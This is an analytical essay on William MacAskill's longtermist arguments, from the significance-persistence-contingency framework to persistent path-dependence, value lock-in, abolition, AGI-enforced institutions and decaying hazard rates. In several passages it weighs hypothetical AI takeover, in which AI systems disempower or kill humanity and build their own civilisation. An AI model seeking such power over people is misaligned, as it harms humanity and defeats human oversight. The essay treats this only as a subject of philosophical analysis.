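# MacAskill on lasting influence over the future, from What We Owe the Future to Better Futures

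## The 2022 framework: significance, persistence and contingency

William MacAskill is a moral philosopher and a co-founder of effective altruism, a movement and research field that looks for the best ways to help others. He was an associate professor at Oxford when *What We Owe the Future* came out in August 2022, and is now a senior research fellow at the research group Forethought (Mounk, *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*). The book argues for longtermism, the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In the scholarly review *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, Plant (2023) sets out the view's three premises: future people count, there could be lots of them, and we can make their lives go better. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation he also co-founded, that he was defending the long term as one priority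 among several. He was less willing to argue in public that it is the most important one.

Much of the book's practical argument depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work humans can. That work includes designing AI. In What We Owe The Future's *End Notes*, MacAskill credits I. J. Good, a wartime codebreaker, with the classic statement of what might follow. Good wrote in the 1960s that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual task could design a better machine, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion.

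Of the three premises, the claim that people today can improve lives in the far future needs the most support, since most of what people do seems to have no effect after a few generations. To identify the exceptions, MacAskill takes the state of affairs that an event brings about and rates it on three factors.

MacAskill's example is the extinction of the glyptodonts, large armoured mammals of the Americas that early humans probably wiped out by hunting around 12,000 years ago. Significance is the average value per unit of time that a state of affairs adds. For the glyptodonts, it is how much worse the world is at any one time without them, counting the loss of the species itself, of its meat and shells, and of its place in the ecosystem. Persistence is how long the state of affairs lasts once someone has brought it about. The absence of glyptodonts may last until the end of the universe.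 (MacAskill suggests assuming an end date, such as the disappearance of the last black hole, to keep the sums finite.) Contingency is the share of that duration that would not have occurred without the event. MacAskill guesses that it was low for the glyptodonts, because if one band of hunters had spared the last of them, another would probably have killed them later. It was extremely high for *Jane Eyre*, because nobody else would ever have written the novel if Charlotte Brontë had not.

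The hunters who killed the last glyptodont caused an extinction that may outlast the stars, but they may have made almost no difference to the long run because they only made it happen sooner.

### The formulas

MacAskill devised the framework with Aron Vallinder, and Teruji Thomas developed it further. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, begin with some feature F of the world, which could be anything from a headache to the existence of civilisation, and an event E. V is the total value that F contributes if E happens, and T is how long F then lasts. ΔV and ΔT are the changes that E makes to V and T, compared with what would have happened otherwise. Then:

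- Sig = ΔV / ΔT
- Per = T
- Con = ΔT / T

Multiplying the three cancels both T and ΔT and leaves ΔV, the value that the event adds. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot be evidence for anything, but it splits one very difficult estimate into three somewhat easier ones. MacAskill and colleagues think even rough figures can help, because events may differ in value by many orders of magnitude.

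Their worked example has four time periods, in which F is worth more the later it is present.

| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of F if present | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Is F present without E? | no | yes | yes | no |
| Is F present with E? | yes | yes | yes | yes |

With the event, F lasts four periods, so persistence is 4. Two of those periods are due to the event, so contingency is 1/2. Those two periods contribute 1 and 8, so significance is the average, 9/2. The product of the three is 9/2 × 4 × 1/2 = 9, which is also the sum of 1 and 8. Significance differs from F's average value per period, both without the event (3) and with it (3.75), because it covers only the periods that the event added.

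MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that these definitions make most intuitive sense when an event mainly lengthens the time for which F is present. If F is civilisation itself, and the event makes civilisation better without making it last longer, then ΔT is zero and the significance formula divides by zero. One solution is to choose a narrower feature whose duration the event does change, such as the dominance of a certain set of values. Another is to use the alternative definitions that MacAskill and colleagues sketch, in which significance is V/T and contingency is ΔV/V. On those definitions, the four-period example becomes 15/4 × 4 × 9/15, which is again 9. They also show how to separate out the probability that F is present at all as a fourth factor, which suits small changes in the chance that civilisation survives.

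Nobody knows how long a moral reform or a political order will last, so applying the framework requires expectations, which are averages weighted by probability. Significance becomes the change in expected value divided by the change in expected duration. Persistence becomes expected duration, and contingency becomes the change in expected duration divided by expected duration. Multiplying the three gives the change in expected value.

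Estimating significance, persistence and contingency separately and then multiplying them can give the wrong answer when the factors are correlated. In an invented example, a reform is worth one unit a year. With even odds, either it lasts 10 years and would never have happened without a certain campaign, or it lasts 990 years and would have happened at the same moment anyway. The campaign has an even chance of adding 10 units, so it is worth 5. But someone who estimates each factor separately will find an average persistence of 500 years and an average contingency of one half, and will conclude that the campaign is worth 250. The correct expected contingency is the 5 years that the campaign adds on average, divided by 500, or one hundredth. MacAskill mentions the problem in an endnote to What We Owe the Future and adds that it will not matter hugely for his purposes. This seems too relaxed,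 because the method will greatly overestimate the value of an action if the changes that last longest tend to be the ones that would have happened anyway.

### Survival and trajectory

In the book, MacAskill uses the framework to identify two ways of helping the long term. The first is to ensure that civilisation survives, by preventing extinction or a collapse from which it never recovers. Extinction scores very high on persistence because it is irreversible. The second is to improve how well things go for as long as civilisation lasts. MacAskill calls this a trajectory change, a term he took from the philosopher Nick Beckstead and narrowed to long-lasting changes in the average value of civilisation over time. In his 2025 essays, he calls the two aims Surviving and Flourishing.

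MacAskill seldom gives probabilities in the main text, but he does in one long endnote. He put the risk of civilisation ending this century at between 0.1 and 1 per cent, leaving aside a takeover by AI systems with goals of their own, which he put at about 3 per cent. He thought the expected value of civilisation's continuing was positive but less than 1 per cent of the best future we could feasibly achieve. It follows that trajectory changes have more than a hundred times the potential upside of ensuring survival, though he added that it is often less clear how to make progress on them. He heavily caveated all these numbers and expected to disagree with several by the time the book appeared. Still, the 2022 endnote already contained the ranking that his later essays defend at length.

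### Abolition as the test case

The historical precedent for a trajectory change that MacAskill examines most closely is the abolition of slavery. Its significance is not in doubt, so the argument is about its contingency, that is, whether slavery would have ended anyway.

MacAskill first rejects the idea that slavery ended because it was no longer profitable. British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, just before Britain abolished the slave trade. When Britain later freed the enslaved people in its colonies, taxpayers paid the planters £20 million in cash, and consumers paid 48 per cent more for sugar over the next four years than in the last four years of slavery. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the economic explanation is now very much out of fashion among historians, most of whom attribute abolition to a cultural change.

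A cultural change could still have been inevitable. The historian David Eltis holds that a general tide towards liberalism in northwestern Europe made abolition very likely, since people who believe in equal rights come under pressure to be consistent. MacAskill replies that societies tolerate glaring moral inconsistencies for long periods: the abuse of a dog causes outrage while billions of animals suffer in factory farms. He also points to the Netherlands, in some sense the first modern economy, where antislavery petitions drew almost no signatures. For him part of the explanation lies with a fairly small group of Quakers, above all Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century campaigner whom contemporaries thought a crank. He leans here on the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, who called the British antislavery movement "a historical accident". (Brown took back the word "accident" in conversation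 with MacAskill, since abolition had many causes, but his book does present the campaign as something that need never have developed.)

MacAskill himself thinks it more likely than not that, if history were rerun a hundred times, between ten and ninety of the reruns would reach today's level of technology with at least 1 per cent of humanity enslaved. This is a cautious estimate, since at the low end of the range abolition would have been very likely.

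Schliesser (2022), in *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, finds the account one-sided because it focuses on Lay and leaves out Toussaint Louverture, John Brown and Lincoln. Moral persuasion then seems to end slavery with little help from revolution, war or payments to slaveowners. MacAskill had anticipated some of this criticism. He writes that enslaved people resisted throughout history, so resistance alone cannot explain why a successful abolitionist campaign arose in Britain and not in earlier slave societies. His endnotes also credit the Haitian Revolution and the risings in Demerara and Jamaica with advancing the British cause. This fairly answers the charge of neglect but does less to support the claim about small groups, because the more that revolts and parliamentary upheavals contributed, the less abolition depended on a few Quakers.

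Plant's doubt is more damaging, and it can be put in the framework's terms. He notes that in other rights movements many people had the same ideas at around the same time, which suggests that any one group speeds up change by decades. Even if the early abolitionists ended slavery 300 years sooner, the contingency over the million years of the book's subtitle would be 300 / 1,000,000, or 0.03 per cent. Abolition would still be a magnificent achievement, but its contingency over the very long run would be low, much like that of the death of the last glyptodont.

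MacAskill's best available answer comes from a thought experiment he put to 80,000 Hours, in which second-century Rome, with its slaves and gladiators, is about to develop AGI. He would worry about that future even if humans kept control of the technology, because the values of Nero or Caligula might then govern it permanently. A 300-year delay in abolition would matter enormously if the world's values became fixed during that time, but very little if people could still correct them later. Abolition therefore cannot support the argument alone, because it counts as a long-term success only if value lock-in is a real prospect.

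Contingency also does not guarantee that people can influence the future deliberately. *The Long Long Long Run*, a review in Democracy Journal, observes that a contingent history might simply be a random one, in which actions matter but nobody can tell how. For example, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) notes in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future*, though not as an objection, that when a few London activists began campaigning in the late 1780s, no one could have predicted how rapidly their movement would spread. MacAskill thinks the effects of changes in values are unusually predictable. That seems plausible once a campaign has succeeded, since people who think slavery is wrong will tend to oppose it wherever they meet it, but it does not help predict which campaigns will succeed.

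### Molten glass and value lock-in

If most periods offer little lasting influence, the present must be unusual for people now to have much. MacAskill compares society today to molten glass, which can be shaped while it is hot but keeps its shape once it cools. He thinks society is malleable now for two reasons. The first is that it is changing quickly. The world economy took many hundreds of years to double in the early agricultural era but only nineteen years in its most recent doubling, and growth at that pace can last thousands of years at most. The second is that humanity is for now a single connected society, which it was not 50,000 years ago and would no longer be if it spread across the galaxy. Wolfendale, in *The Weight of Forever*, calls this view of the present the singular speculative thesis on which the longtermist political programme rests.

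MacAskill uses ancient China as his historical model for a pattern he summarises as "early plasticity, later rigidity". During the Hundred Schools of Thought, Confucians competed with Daoists, Legalists and Mohists. Legalists favoured harsh punishment and a strong state, while Mohists preached impartial concern for everyone. The Qin rulers, influenced by Legalist thinkers, burned books and executed scholars. Under the Han dynasty that followed, Confucianism won out, and it shaped public life for many centuries.

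MacAskill seems to have known that one good example was thin evidence for a pattern. An earlier draft drew on persistence studies, which look for the effects of distant historical events in present-day data. After critics attacked the field's methods, he commissioned a review of some key papers and then left the findings out. In Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), Schliesser complains that MacAskill never offers a measure of plasticity, and that his remarks elsewhere about a homogeneous global culture suggest plasticity is already declining. Plant sees special pleading, and notes that MacAskill himself has written against the idea that we live at the hinge of history. MacAskill replies in his endnotes that the article disputes only that ours is the most influential time ever, and that he thinks the case for its being an enormously influential time is very strong.

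The book's fourth chapter is about value lock-in, in which one value system, or a stable set of them, governs the world for an extremely long time. Past rulers who wanted this were thwarted because they died and their successors had different ideas. AGI could remove that obstacle. In passages that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, MacAskill reasons that software can be copied exactly, so an AGI can outlive any machine it runs on and could pursue the goals it was built with indefinitely. AGI might also speed up technological progress so much that whoever controlled it first, whether a company, a country or the AI systems themselves, gained a decisive lead over everyone else. MacAskill did not think a single all-purpose system was necessary, and he allowed that many narrower systems might together have the same effect. He put the chance of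 value lock-in at more than 10 per cent this century, and at more than 80 per cent at some point if civilisation lasts long enough.

AGI was already part of the argument in 2022 as a route to lock-in, three years before MacAskill named effects of this kind "persistent path-dependence". But he considered it less urgent then. He told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he had looked into arguments for human-level AI within five years and had not found them convincing. In the book's endnotes, he leaned towards building a movement that could act decades later, rather than working immediately on policies that would matter only if AGI came soon. By the time of a later 80,000 Hours interview, he had reorganised his research around what he called "AGI preparedness" because he thought human-level AI might be only a few years away.

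## What persistent path-dependence means

Many longtermists who concentrate on preventing extinction doubt that anything else people do now will make a foreseeable difference in a million years. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, raised this doubt with MacAskill in March 2025 during an online debate, Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025). Mogensen wrote that extinction is permanent, but that the effects of attempts to improve values and institutions are far more likely to fade unless some event locks them in.

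MacAskill answers the objection in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In a footnote, he defines an action's effects as washing out by a given time if the action makes no, or only a negligible, predictable difference to value after that time. The word "predictable" matters because, as MacAskill remarked in the debate, any of our actions changes who will exist in the future. Missing a bus may eventually alter the whole population of the world, so its effects never end. But they still wash out, because nobody can predict whether they will leave the later population better or worse off.

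To escape the objection, an effect has to meet three conditions:

- **Path dependence:** it could easily not have occurred if history had gone differently.
- **Persistence:** in expectation, it lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, assuming that this is long.
- **Predictability:** it changes how valuable we should expect civilisation to be, even in the very distant future.

MacAskill's name for the combination is persistent path-dependence.

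### From a product to a set of conditions

A footnote in Forethought's PDF links the conditions to the 2022 framework. Path dependence corresponds to contingency, predictability corresponds to significance, and persistence appears in both.

Persistent path-dependence in *Better Futures* corresponds only roughly to persistence and contingency in *What We Owe the Future*. Contingency was a fraction, measured against one particular event, whereas path-dependence depends more loosely on whether history could easily have gone another way. Persistence could be any length of time, but *Better Futures* sets a threshold. A reform that lasts 10,000 years does well on the 2022 measure of persistence but fails the 2025 condition if civilisation lasts a billion years.

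Of the three factors, significance changes the most. In the 2022 framework, it measured how much better or worse a state of affairs made the world at a time. The new condition sets no minimum size, but it requires that people can foresee the direction of the change. The 2022 framework implied this requirement by using expected values, because a change has zero expected significance if nobody can tell whether it is for the better. But someone filling in the three factors could easily forget this and treat a big change as a big improvement.

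Unlike a product, the three conditions cannot rank events, since an effect might meet all of them and still be worth very little. They are enough for MacAskill's immediate purpose, which is to answer the objection that nothing except extinction meets them. But correlated factors can still mislead. A reform might seem to meet the conditions because it could last very long and could depend on a particular campaign, even if it would never do both. To avoid this mistake, the conditions have to be applied to the difference that the campaign makes.

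MacAskill's example is whether the United States or China comes to dominate all other countries after the creation of aligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than people that does what its developers intend). He allows that the system of government might later change dramatically in either case, but thinks that which country dominates could still affect the expected value of the long-run future.

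Civilisation lasts equally long under either hegemon, so the basic formulas from 2022 need a narrower feature, such as "rule by these values". Suppose, purely for illustration, that the future has 1,000 periods, that one side's values govern all of them or none, and that each period under those values is worth 1 unit more than it would otherwise be. Some event raises the chance of their governing from 50 to 60 per cent. The expected duration of their rule rises from 500 periods to 600, so persistence is 600 and contingency is 100/600, or 1/6. The event adds 100 units over 100 expected periods, so significance is 1. The event's expected value is then:

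1 × 600 × 1/6 = 100

The alternative definitions from MacAskill and colleagues also work here, and under them civilisation itself can be the feature. Suppose each period is worth 10 units under the rival values and 11 under the favoured ones, and the event raises civilisation's expected value from 10,500 to 10,600. Significance is now the average value per period, 10.6, persistence is 1,000, and contingency is 100/10,600, or just under 1 per cent. The product is again 100. For small changes, this kind of contingency is the percentage change in average value plus the percentage change in duration, so an event can have it by changing either.

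These definitions fit the example better because the victors' values might change beyond recognition. "Rule by these values" would then end, but the effects of the victory would continue.

Both calculations assume that one side's rule is worth 1 unit more per period than the other's. If it is worth 1 unit less, the event does 100 units of harm. For someone who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, the event has an expected value of zero, however long its effects last.

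### Why MacAskill demotes "lock-in"

Value lock-in was the central danger in What We Owe the Future. By 2025, MacAskill was using "lock-in" only as a simplification for large amounts of path-dependence, and he had found no definition that made it anything more than that.

"Lock-in" suggests a state that society cannot leave. Toby Ord writes in The Precipice of things being locked in when they are almost impossible to change. This excludes rulers who could change course but never want to, which MacAskill considers one of the main scenarios the term should cover. Another option is to call a state locked in if it will very probably persist, but whether a state qualifies then depends on how finely one describes it. If the description is coarse, a free and happy society that lasts for thousands of years counts as locked in, which seems wrong. If it is fine, a society that swings forever between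 boom and bust does not count, although it is plainly stuck.

The best definition of lock-in MacAskill knows comes from *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards, and far fewer outcomes still have any real probability. They call it global value lock-in when the feature is the set of values that powerful actors hold. After lock-in, those actors all hold values from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it.

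On this definition, the feature need not exist yet. A treaty could lock in who will own distant galaxies long before anyone reaches them. The definition also doesn't specify how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant", so lock-in is a matter of degree. MacAskill concludes that persistent path-dependence is the more basic idea, and he thinks Finnveden and his co-authors do too. He adds in a footnote that the term "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting the essay, and that it risks making people underestimate how much they can achieve through trajectory changes.

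Demoting "lock-in" changes MacAskill's vocabulary more than his argument. In the Tremlett debate he described a "billiards dynamic", in which path-dependence on some issue today matters mostly because it affects a later lock-in event on the same issue. He thought the rights of digital beings and the governance of space might work this way. Without an eventual lock-in, later events would keep disrupting these early gains. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), which he wrote with Guive Assadi, uses both terms and reserves "lock-in" for arrangements that become effectively permanent.

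### A third of the variance

MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly because of things other than human extinction or disempowerment by AI. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible values from their average, so it measures how widely they are spread.

Suppose, for example, that the future will be worth either 0 or 100, with even odds. The variance would fall by a third if events this century moved the chance of the good outcome to about 79 per cent or about 21 per cent. It would also fall by a third on average if the century had a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome and otherwise left the odds unchanged. MacAskill's claim is therefore large, but it does not correspond to any particular probability of lock-in and is not comparable with his 2022 estimate for value lock-in.

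MacAskill does not show how he arrived at the third. The claim that extinction and AI takeover account for less than half of the fall depends heavily on his view, which he defends elsewhere in the series, that the futures open to a surviving humanity differ dramatically in value. If they were all about equally good, almost all the variance would come from whether humanity survived and kept control. The claim also depends on his view of the probabilities. He told Mogensen that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he had not thought about it much and said a lot depended on what lock-in meant.

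The estimate does not measure influence, because uncertainty also falls when people learn things. If astronomers established by 2100 that there were no aliens within reach, forecasts of the far future would narrow, but nobody would have changed the future. (Read literally, the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* would count this discovery as a lock-in event, though that is presumably not intended.) Influence can also leave variance unchanged. In the example above, a campaign that raised the chance of the good future from 40 to 60 per cent would be among the most important in history, but the variance would be the same before and after. MacAskill needs evidence that people can foresee some of the events that will settle the future, and can push them in a direction they have reason to think better, and an estimate of variance cannot provide it.

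### Whether extinction is a special case

The wash-out objection also assumes that extinction is an exception, with effects that last. Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point is usually thought to raise the chance of there being any civilisation in our part of the universe by the same amount. To favour that reduction, one would only have to believe that civilisation is better than nothing.

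MacAskill replies that something else might take our place. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more than 50 per cent likely that another species would develop intelligence, cumulative culture and advanced technology in the hundreds of millions of years before Earth becomes uninhabitable. If no such species emerged, or if all life on Earth ended, he gives around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our region of the universe. Preventing extinction would then mainly affect who occupies that region. He suggests that this might lower the expected value of preventing extinction by 75 per cent, if the replacements would be as good as us on average. This is consistent with his probabilities, because if each kind of replacement has a 50 per cent chance, there is a 25 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.5) that the region stays empty.

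The calculation depends on how good the replacements would be. If one is 75 per cent likely to appear and would be worth r times as much as human civilisation, then preventing extinction keeps 1 − 0.75r of the long-run value it seemed to have. That is a quarter when r is 1, and five-eighths when r is one half. If the replacement would be more than a third better than us, this value is negative, and the long run would go better without us. This supports MacAskill's main point that even the case for preventing extinction requires some view about how good different civilisations would be.

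His probabilities are open to challenge. Mogensen, drawing on Russell Powell's book Contingency and Convergence, finds it plausible that evolution rarely produces a technological culture like ours, which would make another very unlikely to arise on Earth. MacAskill himself notes that the most likely ways for intelligent life on Earth to end would also threaten the planet's long-term habitability. If the chance of another species replacing us were only 10 per cent, the discount would fall from 75 per cent to 55 per cent, and most of it would then depend on aliens. MacAskill cites theoretical work on aliens by S. Jay Olson and by Robin Hanson and colleagues.

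Maxime Riché, another participant in the Tremlett debate, suggested a reduction of 75 to 90 per cent on similar grounds. MacAskill called the idea one of his reasons for favouring trajectory change, but thought it could reduce the value of preventing extinction by a factor of ten at most, and Riché agreed. The remaining value would still be astronomical, so the discount matters only when comparing preventing extinction with other ways of helping the long term, and it does not show that the effects of any of those would last.

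The assumption that replacements would be equally good is harder to defend, and it fits badly with MacAskill's own position. Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, rejected it because he has some control over what humans do in the future and none over what aliens do. Riché replied that the question was about expected value, and that we know too little to say whether descending from humans makes a civilisation better or worse. MacAskill was sympathetic to Riché but argued that if people can now raise or lower the value of Earth's future, the choice of which possible value to assign to the aliens is arbitrary. He thought it better to ask how our prospects compare with those of a randomly chosen civilisation, and said they could be quite a bit better or worse. The 75 per cent figure is therefore best understood as the conclusion of a sceptic who thinks nobody can predict which civilisations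 will be good, and someone who shares MacAskill's confidence that we can steer the future has no particular reason to accept it.

AI takeover is a more awkward case for the sceptic. AI systems that disempowered or killed humanity would probably build a growing civilisation of their own. Preventing a takeover therefore improves the long-run future only if that civilisation would be worse than a human one, and the sceptic considers that kind of judgement hopeless. MacAskill sees no strong reason to think we could make this judgement if we couldn't also judge whether American or Chinese hegemony would lead to a better future.

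The sceptic could reply that an AI civilisation would contain no one who matters morally. Greg Colbourn, who advocates a global moratorium on advanced AI development, expects that an AI that took over would not be conscious, since it would share no evolutionary history or biology with us. If he is right, the result might be no better than an empty universe, and the sceptic could oppose takeover on the same grounds as extinction. MacAskill thinks there is at least an 80 per cent chance that many conscious AIs would exist after a takeover. His argument depends on something like this being true, and the question is very far from settled.

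The sceptic might instead concede only the easiest comparisons. Riché, for instance, treats human and alien civilisations as similar because each has some chance of giving its AI good values, whereas a misaligned AI has already missed that chance. This is a reason to expect an AI-run future to be worse, but it doesn't help us choose between two human-run ones. MacAskill responds to views of this kind that human-run futures probably vary dramatically in value too, even if they resemble one another more than they resemble anything an AI would build. That may be so, but the variation helps only if someone can tell in advance which hegemon would lead to the better futures. The argument from AI takeover is a good reply to someone who refuses to compare any civilisations, but each comparison still needs its own defence. A sceptic who accepted that American rule would be better for a century could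 still expect the two orders to gradually become indistinguishable, and say that MacAskill has to explain what would prevent this.

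## Why effects might last, and why soon

MacAskill argues that influence has usually faded because rulers died, their heirs wanted different things, and plagues, inventions and foreign armies upset what they had built. In the Forethought essay, he argues that new technology may remove most of these causes of change, possibly within the lifetimes of people alive today. Since people with power have so often tried to keep it, he expects that someone would take the opportunity to make their influence last.

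MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that almost nothing in history has had persistent path-dependent effects, though he doesn't quite believe it. (A footnote suggests that inventions made before the Industrial Revolution brought forward all later technological progress and so made every subsequent generation richer.) He replies that past flux does not imply future flux. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, but it always settles in a single slot. The analogy shows only that a long period of change can end. The ball settles because friction slows it, so MacAskill has to identify something that would slow historical change.

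### Greater control over the future

His most detailed mechanism is an institution that AGI enforces. A country, company or alliance that dominates the world and wants its constitution to last could train an AGI with the goal of enforcing it, then put the AGI in charge of the country or of the robots that serve as its army and police. It could store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all. As the working systems learn and change, it could reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means. Two rival powers could bind each other by treaty in the same way, if each could inspect the other's AI systems well enough to trust them.

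The copying and checking are the most convincing part of this. But the first step requires the hegemon to give an AGI exactly the goal it wants, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If the attempt fails, the system might still last, but it would not carry out its founders' values. Backups also don't resolve ambiguity, even if they protect against drift. Madison and Hamilton soon disagreed about what their own constitution allowed, and a perfect copy of either man would still have to decide how it applied to things he had never imagined.

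Death limits how long anyone can hold power, and immortality would remove that limit. Digital minds do not age, and medicine might eventually stop biological ageing too. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s uploading his mind, or training an AGI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

Even immortal rulers might change their minds, but they might also be able to prevent this by editing their own beliefs and preferences. A zealot could make his faith immune to evidence. Some preferences would be self-sustaining, such as a wish to obey a particular teacher and to keep that wish. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might also face strong social pressure to make themselves permanently abhor whatever views their community condemns.

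Rulers who accepted death could instead design their successors. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs with preferences chosen by their makers. A dictator could build citizens who approve of him, and would then not need to spy on them. A free society could also entrench its values this way. If moral progress happens partly because young people grow up without their elders' convictions, a generation that designs its children to share its morals may end that progress.

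MacAskill concedes that a dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on his values. He thinks such reflection would be less likely than in an open society, because a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, he and Assadi add that a ruler might deliberately avoid learning what is morally valuable so that his preferences don't change. But even a ruler who never hears a good argument can change through boredom, whim or paranoia, and nobody has observed a mind that is thousands of years old. Immortality alone therefore seems a weak guarantee of constant values. The guarantee would be much stronger if the ruler also fixed his own preferences, but MacAskill doesn't estimate how many rulers would want to do that.

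### Fewer disruptions

The other mechanisms protect a ruler's plans from interference. One is technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which society has discovered essentially everything it could, so no new invention could upset the existing order. Well before that point, better forecasting might prevent most of the blunders that have led rulers to lose power, and better technology might contain disease, floods and droughts.

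A world government, or a country that dominated all others, would have no competitors forcing it to adapt. MacAskill thinks a global dictatorship would probably be especially bad, because people who seize that much power are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. This gives him some basis for predicting whether the effects would be good or bad, as well as how long they would last.

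Even without a hegemon, borders could freeze if defending territory were much easier and cheaper than attacking it, a condition that international relations theorists call defence-dominance. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers developed ways to overcome them. At technological maturity, there would be no new ways to develop, so a defensive advantage could last.

MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that someone defending a star system would have the advantage over an attacker, though he isn't confident. An attacker would have to move forces across many light years, probably in view of the defender. The attacker's information about targets would be years out of date, and the defender could keep moving its resources at random. A cloud of dust around the system could wreck anything arriving at close to the speed of light, and the defender could threaten to destroy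 whatever the attacker hoped to gain.

The first allocation of star systems might then last indefinitely. A rule of finders keepers would favour whoever was most powerful when settlement began, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. Settlement could begin soon after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

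However, in a footnote, MacAskill denies that frozen territory would by itself amount to lock-in, because ideas could still spread without any change in who owned the territory. He and Assadi are less careful in the 2026 paper, where they write that each group's values and system of government would be locked in along with its territory. The footnote is more plausible, since Christianity became the dominant religion of the Roman Empire without conquering any of its provinces.

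### Lock-in escape velocity

A group would not need all this technology when it first took power. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a new world government who can very probably stay in office for 10 years. They use that time to secure another 20 years, then those 20 to secure 40, and so on. He calls this lock-in escape velocity, by analogy with the idea that people could live indefinitely once medicine extended life expectancy faster than they aged.

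He suggests that the American founders may already have done something like this. Their liberal values have lasted for over 250 years in modified but recognisable form, and would last far longer if the United States won the race to superintelligence and built AGI-enforced institutions on them. But the founders' constitution accommodated slavery, so whether their values have lasted depends heavily on how much change "recognisable" allows.

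Suppose, for illustration, that a group's first term in power lasts 10 years, each later term is twice as long as the one before, and the group has a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each term. After 20 terms, or about 10 million years, its chance of still being in power is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. But that chance keeps falling towards zero with each further term.

MacAskill gives the general rule in a footnote. Let h(t) be the hazard rate, which is the risk per unit of time of losing power at time t, given that the group has kept it until then. The probability of still being in power at time t is:

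S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(s) ds)

The group has some chance of ruling forever only if the hazard, added up over all future time, is finite. MacAskill notes that the hazard must therefore fall faster than 1/t. In the illustration, each term carries the same risk but lasts twice as long as the one before, so the yearly hazard falls roughly as 1/t, which is just too slow.

A hazard that falls slightly faster than 1/t may not be enough either. For example, the running total of a hazard of 1/(t log t) grows like log log t, which increases extremely slowly but without limit. With doubling terms, this is equivalent to dividing the 5 per cent risk by the number of the term, which gives 5 per cent, 2.5 per cent, 1.7 per cent and so on. These risks also add up to infinity. If the risk instead halves every term, the sum is only 10 per cent, and the group has about a 90 per cent chance of ruling for ever.

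| Risk of losing power | After 10 million years | After 1.3 billion years | After 88 trillion years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% every 10 years | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| 5% every doubling term | 36% | 25% | 11% | 0 |
| 5% divided by the term's number | 83% | 82% | 80% | 0 |
| 5%, halving every term | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

MacAskill's argument requires a risk that falls over time, but not permanence. The second row arguably meets his condition for persistence even if civilisation lasts until the last stars burn out, in about 100 trillion years. The result also depends heavily on the size of the risk. At 20 per cent per doubling term, the chance of lasting 10 million years is only about 1 per cent.

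### The washout critics

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney works out what happens if the risk does not fall. In his model, a project aims to put the world into a better state, and the difference it makes lasts until the first "exogenous nullifying event", after which the state of the world no longer depends on whether the project succeeded. If the project prevented human extinction, for example, the event could be a later catastrophe that killed everyone, or the arrival of another civilisation that would have taken humanity's place. Tarsney assumes that these events occur at a constant average rate r, starting a thousand years from now, so the chance that the difference survives to time t is e^(−rt).

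He then compares spending $1 million on reducing existential risk with spending it on public health in poor countries. Under deliberately cautious assumptions, and if humanity eventually settles other star systems, reducing existential risk does more good when r is below about 0.000135 a year, or one nullifying event every 7,400 years. If humanity never leaves the solar system, the rate must be below about one event every 80 million years.

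Once Tarsney allows for uncertainty about r and the other figures, the longtermist option has the higher expected value, but perhaps only because of minuscule probabilities of astronomical value. He adds, more worryingly for MacAskill, that changes to values and institutions seem easier to undo than extinction, and easier to achieve later if the first attempt fails, so r may be significantly higher for them. A higher r could greatly reduce expected value, because the settled region grows with the cube of time and most of the value therefore comes late. In parts of the model, a tenfold increase in r reduces expected value about ten-thousandfold.

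MacAskill can reply that AGI might remove the things that make values easy to undo today. A lock-in this century would also happen long before Tarsney's constant rate begins to apply. And Tarsney points out that uncertainty about a fixed rate has the same effect as a falling rate. Suppose that a new regime is equally likely to be fragile, with a 1 per cent risk of collapse each year, or sturdy, with a risk of one in a million. If it survives a thousand years, it is almost certainly sturdy. But this helps MacAskill only partly, because surviving doesn't make the regime any safer. Its chance of lasting a thousand years was only about 50 per cent at the start, because that was the chance that it was sturdy.

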